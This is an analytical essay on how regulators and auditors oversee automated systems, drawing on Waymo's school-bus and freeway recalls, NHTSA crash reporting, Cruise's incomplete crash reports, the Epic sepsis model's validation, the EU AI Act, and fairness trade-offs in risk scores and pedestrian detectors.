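In the EU, a manufacturer must get a national authority to approve each type of vehicle before selling it, and the approval holds in every member state. For fully automated vehicles, a 2022 regulation requires the authority to audit the company's safety management and test the vehicle, and it capped approvals at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. National governments still decide where these vehicles may run. If a vehicle proves dangerous, national authorities can restrict it or take it off the market. The European Commission can order a recall across the EU and fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

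Many of the EU's technical rules come from a United Nations forum in Geneva, whose participating countries recognise one another's approvals. The United States does not take part in that system. One UN regulation already covers Level 3 driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, and in January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft for automated driving systems in general.

A UN regulation on software updates would matter most to a company such as Waymo. Under it, a manufacturer must check whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, get the approval extended before sending the update out. Waymo needed no such permission for the updates it sent to its American cars. An outside check might stop a bad update, but it could also delay a fix while cars on the road keep making the mistake.

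### The school-bus recall

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the company's trouble with school buses to software released on August 20, 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and the new release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove past its flashing lights to make room.

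Waymo sent the release to most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. In October engineers saw that cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. The Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent fix on October 30. It reached all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, with the last updated eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its Safety Board did not decide to declare a recall until December 2, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses.

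By then NHTSA was investigating, and authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. The company refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, but its recall report gives no figures for the comparison.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes two cases in January 2026, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one in Austin on March 25. The cases did not all have the same cause. In the January case with the remote assistant, the car stopped correctly but then passed the bus because of the assistant's answer, so correcting the August fault could not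 have prevented it.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the recall update. The Austin school district had documented 19 school bus violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

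Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes this reply, points out that a query is not a finding and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

The missing total matters because most incidents can come after a fix even if the fix made them less frequent. The August fault was widespread for about two months before the update. Nearly a year passed between the update and the query, including about nine months of school. If there were 10 incidents before the update and 20 after it, two-thirds would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate during term would have fallen from about five to about two. If the fleet also grew, the rate per car would have fallen even further.

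Waymo's reply doesn't settle the matter either. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues one, and the months since March include the summer holidays. The NTSB may eventually explain the later incidents, but it can only recommend changes. Koopman judges in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully fix the problem, and expects the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

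### The freeway recalls

Waymo's freeway driving went through several rounds of restriction and repair in one year. The table draws on NHTSA's record of the first freeway recall and on two accounts of the November filing: *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
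|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six events in which cars passed ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving, began a software update on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25 |
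| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo sent out an update on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11 |

Waymo designed the June update to recognise roadworks better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in a closure. The update may have helped, but nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars passed safely before and after it, so outsiders can't calculate the change. It did not end the problem, and the November 6 update failed within three days.

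The November 5 incursion happened on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents. This time it tried an update first, and its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes four days after the Burlingame incident.

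KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited both November incidents and noted that they happened after the restrictions and fixes that followed May 18. Waymo could still operate on ordinary streets under the ban.

Waymo told the Associated Press that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It said it had also restricted freeway trips in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, calls this national pause voluntary. That is true only outside California, and the pause there came within about a week of the California ban.

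The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the incursions were safe. Even if one incursion in 20 hurt somebody, the chance of no injuries in 11 incursions would be about 57% (0.95^11).

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for that problem. In the meantime the cars stay off freeways. The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer until something obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on November 6. A spokesperson described both recalls to Gizmodo as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

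Keeping cars away from a hazard is often quicker than enabling them to handle it. Waymo took this approach to floods in spring 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads. According to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the cars' maps by April 20, while a permanent remedy was still in development.

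### One fix or one fault for the whole fleet

Supporters of driverless cars often argue that when one car makes a mistake, engineers correct it across the fleet and no car makes it again. The school-bus case supports part of this argument, because Waymo's urgent update reached every affected car in 12 days. After an ordinary recall, a quarter or more of the cars can go unrepaired for years because their owners never bring them in.

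But the fault had also reached those 3,067 cars through an update. In both cases the company quickly changed the whole fleet, but its cars went on making similar mistakes, sometimes for different reasons. Some cars had passed a sign at a ramp and others had driven between cones, and a fix for one layout may do little for the other.

An invented example shows how correlated errors differ from ordinary bad driving. Ten taxis pass the same roadworks each night, and each has a 1% chance of driving into them. If their errors are independent, one taxi drives in about every ten nights, and two or more drive in on the same night only about once in 230 nights. Suppose instead that they all run the same software and read the cones the same way. On 99 nights out of 100 none drives in, and on the other night all ten do. Both fleets average the same number of errors per mile, so that rate would not distinguish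 them, but the second fleet can do much more damage in one night.

The second fleet is also easier to stop. Once the first taxi enters a closed road, the company knows the other nine will do the same. If it immediately barred its cars from that road, the fleet would have one incursion in 100 nights instead of ten, fewer than ten independent drivers would have. Shared software is therefore an advantage if someone notices the first error and halts the other cars in time. On November 5 nobody did this in time to prevent three Waymos from entering the same closure.

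Human errors aren't fully independent either. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin, and some may have done so because the car in front did. But they didn't share software that would cause drivers in Atlanta to make the same mistake that week.

Companies can limit shared faults by trying a release on a few cars first. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, but the fault still spread with it. Rare faults are hard to catch this way. If a fault appears in one of every 500 encounters with a stopped school bus, the trial cars need about 1,500 encounters for a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Engineers can simulate many more encounters, but only of the kinds they think to include. A company can also go back to the previous version. Doing so would have removed the school-bus fault sooner, but it would also have undone any other improvements in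 the August release.

### How states control human drivers

States check human drivers much less than driverless services before allowing them on the road. An American learner typically passes a written test, an eye test and a short drive with an examiner, and can then drive on almost any road in any weather. California approves a driverless service only for particular areas and conditions.

Hardly anyone monitors human drivers after they pass their driving test. Police and cameras catch a small share of offences, so a driver may read messages at the wheel for years. Surveys of American school-bus drivers imply that motorists illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year. Waymo's cars, by contrast, record their driving, so the company can look for faults before they hurt anyone, as it did in October 2025.

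People do sometimes learn from being caught. An officer in the Austin school district's police told the television station KXAN that 98% of drivers who got one ticket for passing a stopped school bus did not get another, and contrasted this with Waymo's software. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because the company receives the tickets for every car it runs. Most motorists seldom meet a stopped school bus, so few would get a second ticket even if they had learned nothing.

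Governments take bad drivers off the road one at a time. A British driver who collects 12 penalty points within three years usually loses their licence for at least six months. In Texas, a court can suspend a licence for up to six months after a second conviction for passing a school bus. The $300 tickets from Austin's bus cameras are civil penalties on the vehicle's owner, so even a person who received 19 of them would not automatically lose their licence. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators has estimated that about three-quarters of suspended drivers keep driving.

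These rules don't transfer easily to a fleet. In early 2026 Waymo's cars were driving roughly 4 million miles a week, about as far as 300 typical Americans drive in a year. Counting all the fleet's offences as one driver's would ban almost any large operator. But treating each car as a separate driver would be too lenient, since 19 cars with one offence each would all stay on the road, and the next car would have the same fault. A fairer measure would be each software version's failure rate per school bus or closure it meets, compared with the human rate. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published that figure.

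California's freeway ban resembles a licence condition, such as a rule that a new driver may not drive at night. A narrow restriction makes sense if the cars drive well elsewhere, because a total ban would put many of their passengers back in cars with human drivers. The freeway ban is also easier to enforce than a driver's suspended licence, since one order to one company covers every car. But much of the evidence the state needs before lifting the ban will have to come from Waymo itself.

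## What an audit is and who can carry one out

Before California lifts its freeway ban, it can take Waymo's word that the cars now recognise closed lanes or have someone examine the company's evidence. The examination counts as an audit if the examiner compares the system with a stated standard and can report that the system fails to meet it.

People also use "audit" to mean testing, monitoring or certification, which are different. Engineers test a car's software when they run it past 1,000 simulated school buses and count how often it stops. They monitor it when they count how many real school buses the fleet passes without stopping each week. An auditor checks whether those counts are accurate and whether the software's performance is good enough. Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a standard. American manufacturers, for example, certify their own cars.

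### What an audit needs

An auditor needs a standard that a system could fail, such as a limit of one illegal pass per 10,000 stopped school buses. "Drive responsibly" is too vague, because a company can always argue that its cars do. The auditor also needs enough access to find failures, because if the company picks which test results to hand over, the auditor will mostly see successful ones.

Auditors must also be competent in every field that matters to the system. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a review board whose members know a lot about running vehicles safely but little about machine learning. Engineers could give such a board a plausible but flawed explanation without any member noticing the flaw.

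Koopman counts a review as independent only if the reviewers have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. This is stricter than ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, whose highest level of independence requires a reviewer from a different department. That reviewer might still own stock options that become worthless if the launch is late. UL 4600, a stricter standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and to have taken no part in the engineering. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also vouch for their independence.

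Finally, failing an audit has to have consequences. A bad result might block the release, lead to a list of repairs, or be filed and ignored. Koopman points out that if a release depends on passing, managers who want to launch on time have a reason to fix whatever the auditor finds.

### Who can do it

An internal audit does well on access, competence and consequences. Waymo's staff know its system best and can examine its code and driving records, and its Safety Board can refuse a release. An internal audit does badly on independence, because everyone involved works for a business that earns money only when the cars run. Waymo also sets its own pass marks and keeps them secret.

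An audit firm paid by a company is outside the company's chain of command, but the company chooses the firm, decides what it examines and can hire a different one the next year. Paid auditors missed a fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland (a separate company from TÜV SÜD, Waymo's auditor) checked the maker's quality system for more than a decade. It announced its visits in advance, and the maker's staff hid the industrial silicone they were using in place of the approved gel. The auditors approved the paperwork. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusually high number of ruptured implants.

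Regulators can demand records and punish a company that withholds them, but they may still lack a standard to audit against. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) shows that the agency only began to write one for driving software in March 2026. The same document lists the agency's aims as safety, the removal of unnecessary regulatory barriers and the commercial deployment of driverless vehicles. An agency that aims for commercial deployment isn't wholly neutral, though it has nothing like a company's financial stake.

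Uninvited outsiders can also carry out audits, such as university researchers, journalists or a school district with cameras on its buses. The company can't choose or dismiss them. They usually have little access and no power to stop anything, so they do best where somebody other than the maker keeps the records. Hospitals keep their own records, which allowed a group of researchers in 2021 to check a system already in use across the United States.

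### The sepsis model that outsiders tested

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill within days. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had given its customers accuracy figures for the model but had not published an evaluation that others could check.

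*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) is a study by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had the software. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

To measure how well the scores separated the two groups, the researchers used the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

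At the alert setting they examined, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%. A nurse responding to the alerts would have seen about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Changing the alert setting would trade misses against false alarms, but it would not improve the 0.63, because that figure already covers every possible setting. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients might improve it. The Michigan researchers also tested the model in only one hospital system and defined sepsis differently from Epic. But when Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested it at nine other hospitals in 2023, the results ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, all below Epic's range.

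The researchers could publish their findings but had no power to withdraw the model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it, changed how it defined the onset of sepsis, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. This was more than a year after the findings were published, and many hospitals kept using the old version in the meantime.

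### How to build and attack a safety case

For driverless cars, no outsider has records like Michigan's, so auditors mostly examine the safety case, a document that the company writes. The company starts with a broad claim, for example that its cars pose no unreasonable risk in Austin, then splits that claim into narrower ones until it can support each with evidence. Waymo includes the results of its twelve release criteria in its safety case, along with other evidence about its processes and performance.

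Suppose one of the narrow claims is that a car will stop for a school bus with flashing lights and wait until the lights turn off, and the company's evidence is 3,000 simulated encounters in which the car never moved too early. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the simulations resemble real encounters and that the cars on the road run the software the engineers tested.

An auditor could start with the number of successes. A run of 3,000 without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 1,000. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week might still drive past one without stopping each week, on average.

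The weakest point is the assumption that the software hasn't changed. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault, so an auditor couldn't have found it in simulations from July. The auditor should therefore ask which version each test used and which tests the company repeated after the last update. An auditor relying on this evidence would also have missed the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin, unless the simulations included assistants who make mistakes.

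People who write a safety case usually believe the system is safe, and may look mainly for evidence that it is. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. The independent adviser, the firm QinetiQ, signed off on the work anyway.

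### What auditors have reviewed at driverless-car companies

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited its programmes for managing its safety case and running remote assistance. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and spent several days watching the remote assistants at work. They concluded that both programmes followed guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium, and that the safety-case programme also met ISO 15026-2, an international standard. TÜV SÜD had earlier evaluated Waymo's programme for police and fire crews.

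This was a real check, because the auditors could have found that Waymo's staff ignored its policies. But ISO 15026-2 covers how to set out a safety case and sets no limit on how many school buses a car may pass. In the month of the announcement, Waymo was still replacing the software that drove past buses. Two months later, one of the assistants whose programme had just passed made the mistake in Austin. Both events show that a parent in Austin can learn little from a pass of this kind. They aren't evidence of poor auditing, since the auditors had examined procedures and any procedure allows some errors. Waymo's announcement gives the auditors' favourable conclusions but doesn't list any weaknesses or recommendations.

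Tech Brew (2024) reported that Gatik, which runs delivery trucks between warehouses and shops, had hired TÜV SÜD and Edge Case Research and would make the findings public. Gatik (2025) issued a press release in April 2025, then replaced it with a corrected version that describes TÜV SÜD's work as a "preliminary assessment" of Gatik's approach and a "progress checkpoint". In a quotation displayed with the release, the chief executive still calls the work an "independently-validated audit", while the text quotes the same executive calling it an "independent review". Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025), posted a few days later, announces a "flawless progress report". Companies that report their auditors' findings in their own words will tend to choose favourable ones.

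The truck developer Torc describes a deeper review, in which an outside firm judges whether the arguments in its safety case hold and whether the evidence for each claim is good enough. In August 2025, Torc named Edge Case as its assessor in a "strategic collaboration" that is also meant to improve the safety case (Torc, 2025). Koopman argues that an outside team can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but loses its independence if it does both. Whether Torc's arrangement meets that standard depends on whether the same people suggest improvements and give the verdict.

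These companies volunteered, and Gatik says its assessment far exceeds what any law requires. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) would have regulators ask every applicant whether competent, independent auditors have passed its safety case. An unfavourable audit would then have consequences. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted global rules for driverless vehicles, and NHTSA lists a valid safety case among the requirements in the draft. The United States voted in favour, but the vote doesn't change American law. A federal safety standard has to be objective, and it is hard to write an objective test of whether an argument is convincing.

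### What companies must report

American regulators rely on crash reports more than on audits. Under the Standing General Order, NHTSA requires about 100 named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or a Level 2 assistance system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on June 16, 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* compares it with the previous rules:

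| Event | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar person | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| An airbag goes off | Report within five days | Same |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | Same for automated driving; no longer a reason to report a Level 2 crash |
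| Any other crash in automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| A month with no crashes | Report saying so | No report |

If several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, one report is now usually enough. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

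NHTSA's case for the longer deadline is reasonable. Companies had to keep staff on call at weekends to meet the one-day limit, and the agency often didn't follow up for several days. But under the narrower rule for minor crashes, there may now be no federal record if a driverless car brakes for no reason and the car behind bumps it gently, even though needless braking is one of the main ways such a car can fail. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA accepts that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still, but found that reports of minor damage seldom led to action.

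The order also covers only crashes. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus fault, so the order did not require it to report those incidents. Several of the fourteen comments that NHTSA received in spring 2026 asked for broader reporting, but the agency refused to add near misses because of the extra work for companies.

The reports lead to action. NHTSA received 517 reports of alleged crashes in automated driving between mid-June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, its contacts with companies had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

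### Crashes without miles

The number 517 doesn't show whether driverless cars are safe, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far the cars drove. IIHS had this problem when it reviewed the reports for 2021 to 2024. It judged that 89 crashes involving Waymo's vehicles, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving those of Zoox, an Amazon company, were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Only Waymo gave its driverless mileage, which was about 50 million miles. It had 64 of its 89 crashes in those miles, or about 1.3 per million miles.

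At Waymo's rate, a fleet would have ten crashes in nearly 8 million miles. Zoox's record was better than Waymo's if it drove further than that, and about eight times worse if it drove one million miles. A human supervisor may also have been at the wheel for some of those miles, and companies don't have to disclose that either.

In May 2026, NHTSA refused to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. It said the order was an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and was not designed for comparing companies. The agency can ask for a company's mileage once it opens an investigation. A single terrible crash justifies a call to the company whatever the mileage, but many defects first appear as a trend. Without mileage, a rise from 10 reports a month to 20 could mean that the software got worse or that the fleet doubled.

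The agency also mentioned the burden of reporting. It expects 67 companies to report crashes in automated driving, and it estimates the total work under the order at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. If each of the 67 spent two hours a month on a mileage report, that would add about 1,600 hours, or 8%. At the agency's labour cost of $126 an hour, this would cost the industry about $200,000 a year. That seems cheap for mileage data that would let anyone calculate a crash rate.

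Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade group, complains that the federal data are of limited use because they lack this context. Operators of driverless fleets have the missing numbers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that Waymo supports fuller reporting and that the driverless-vehicle industry's association has proposed a national data repository, but that legislation has stalled. Waymo has an obvious interest in fuller reporting, since its published record is good and its rivals' records are unknown.

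### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The order also depends on companies reporting everything that happened. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise's reports of October 3 and October 11 left out the dragging. The company had sent the agency a video of the whole event before it filed the first report, but it did not describe the dragging in a report until November 3. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging from the start. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

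The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise then halted driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and paid another $500,000. General Motors, which owned Cruise and had spent more than $10 billion on it, stopped funding the taxi business that December. Losing the permits and the public's trust did Cruise much more damage than the fines.

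The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its software changes, its known traffic violations, the safety metrics it used and their pass marks, and its mileage in each postcode area. The agency has therefore already required one company to report most of what outsiders would like to know about every such company, though it did so less than three months before Cruise's owner gave up on robotaxis.

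Some commenters in 2026 asked NHTSA to have crash reports independently verified. NHTSA declined, partly because verification would delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh. That is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them. The agency could still compare a random sample with the cars' recordings afterwards, and in Cruise's case it already had the video.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

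The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that sorts patients in emergency care. The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, give users clear instructions, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The maker must also design the system so that people can oversee it.

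For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the maker checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. No outside body has to review the system before sale. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need an outside assessor, unless the maker follows recognised standards. AI in a product that already needs outside approval goes through that product's usual procedure, so an independent body examines most diagnostic software as a medical device. Whether a tool for sorting emergency-room patients gets an outside check could therefore depend on whether it counts as a medical device.

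Authorities can inspect a system after it goes on sale, order its withdrawal and impose fines, so a false declaration has consequences if someone discovers it. But inspectors also need something to measure, and Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act warns against unfair bias without saying how to quantify it. Two makers could choose different measures of fairness and both declare that they comply. Teodorescu and colleagues want companies to publish yearly self-assessments on a common platform, with scores that an outside body could audit.

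The Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which already include an audit. It doesn't impose its requirements on carmakers directly, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle-approval rules. The Act entirely exempts systems for purely military use.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay is defensible because the bodies writing the detailed technical standards had fallen behind, and without those standards companies would have had to guess what "accurate" or "robust" required. But it leaves patients without the protection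 for at least another year.

### Secrecy against access

Companies have some good reasons to limit auditors' access. A rival could copy code or training methods. Someone who knew exactly how a car recognises a stop sign could design a sticker that prevents the car from recognising it. If an auditor published its test scenes, companies could train their software to handle those scenes and little else. Crash recordings and hospital data include passers-by and patients who never agreed to appear in an audit.

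These reasons apply much more to some kinds of information than to others. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and still leads the American market, so publishing the same figure is unlikely to ruin a competitor. Crash narratives are more sensitive, and the Standing General Order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep them confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. In 2025 the public versions of Tesla's robotaxi reports had their narratives blacked out. But Cruise left out of its narrative that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and when the public can't read the narrative, only the regulator can notice such an omission.

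An auditor often doesn't need to see a system's code. The Michigan researchers never saw Epic's, but the scores and the patients' records were enough. A testing body could send a driverless car's software thousands of unpublished scenes and record what it does, while the code stays on the company's computers. Under the AI Act, inspectors can demand documents and data, but they get the source code only if they need it and other methods have failed, and they must keep it confidential.

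Confidential access protects the company but requires everyone else to trust the inspector. The public could check more if the inspector held back only the code and the scenes and published the standard, the number of tests and failures, and the company's reply, none of which would help anyone build a rival car.

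## Systematic bias in machines and in people

An auditor looking for systematic bias has to compare groups of people, and the result depends on what the auditor compares. For a medical test, the auditor could compare miss rates among the ill, false-alarm rates among the healthy, or outcomes such as how long each group waits for treatment.

Unequal outcomes can occur without errors. Younger patients in the UK waited longer for livers even when the computer calculated their scores as its designers intended.

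Which difference matters most depends on the harm. Most patients would worry more about a missed tumour than a needless biopsy, while a defendant would worry more about being wrongly judged dangerous.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a test screens 1,000 people in each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have the disease. In both groups, the test misses 20% of the people who are ill, and 80% of the people it flags are ill. Statisticians call this second figure the test's precision.

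| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 200 |
| Ill people the test flags | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy people | 500 | 800 |
| Healthy people the test flags | 100 | 40 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

Yet a healthy person in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to get a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects these numbers:

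false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the disease. At 80% precision, there is one false alarm for every four correct flags in any group. Group A has more ill people, so it gets more correct flags and therefore more false alarms, spread among fewer healthy people.

Changing the test to equalize the false-alarm rates would create a different inequality. If its makers raised group B's false-alarm rate to 20% without changing the miss rate, the test would flag 160 healthy people and 160 ill people in that group, so half of those flags would be wrong. If they instead cut group A's rate to 5% and kept the precision at 80%, the test could flag only 25 healthy people and 100 ill people, so it would miss 400 of the 500 ill people in that group.

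Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the Broward County, Florida, data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ that much, a score that is equally reliable for both groups can't avoid some imbalance in its errors. But courts learn of reoffending mostly through arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded rates are themselves biased, and the formula can't reveal that bias.

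Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three requirements. Among people with a score of 30%, for example, about 30% in each group should have the condition. People who have the condition should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. A score can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true.

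The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result is "equally true" of human decision-makers. If base rates differ, any imperfect doctor, judge or program will therefore treat the groups unequally by some measure. A machine's failure on one of these measures is a weak argument for replacing it with a person, unless somebody has checked the person by the same measure.

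### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

This conflict does not excuse carmakers whose detectors miss some groups of pedestrians more often than others. When a detector raises a false alarm, it has usually mistaken a shadow or a signpost for a person, so there is no age or skin colour to compare. Carmakers therefore don't have to accept more misses among children to keep false alarms equal between children and adults.

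In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight commonly used research detectors, which mark the people they find in street photographs. They took 8,311 images from four collections shot from cars in Europe and the United States. Two people labelled the pedestrians by apparent sex and age, producing 16,070 labels for sex and 20,115 for age. The American images already had 3,513 labels for skin tone. The researchers included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in plain view, and counted a detection if the detector's box overlapped the person's true outline box by more than half.

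On average the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper gives nearly the same gap for age but a very different one for skin tone:

| Difference in average miss rate, in percentage points | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Children minus adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Women minus men | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Dark-skinned minus light-skinned | 7.52 | −0.44 |

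In the later version, the detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians very slightly more often, a difference that chance could explain. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had accounted for nearly all of the original gap, each missing dark-skinned pedestrians about 30 percentage points more often. In the later version's breakdowns by weather and contrast, both usually missed light-skinned pedestrians a little more often. Chance is very unlikely to create or remove a 30-point gap, so the original gap probably came from a fault in the analysis. People who still cite it as evidence that driverless cars endanger Black pedestrians are using a figure that the later version replaced.

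The new figure doesn't prove that the detectors treat skin tones equally. It comes from only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, all in one collection, so a real difference of two or three points could easily have escaped notice.

The evidence for the age gap is much stronger. The images contained only 591 children, but a 20-point difference in a sample that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it persisted when the researchers discarded up to 80% of the adults to make the groups closer in size. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found that in an older set of photographs, all 24 of the best detectors missed children more often than adults.

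Detectors miss children more often partly because children are smaller. A child 1.2 metres tall who stands 20 metres away looks as tall in a photograph as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. If a detector needs a person to appear at least that tall, a car travelling at 30 mph will recognise the child 10 metres, or about three-quarters of a second, later than the adult. Children are also rarer in the photographs detectors learn from, and Brandão adds that they run, play and bend down more than adults do.

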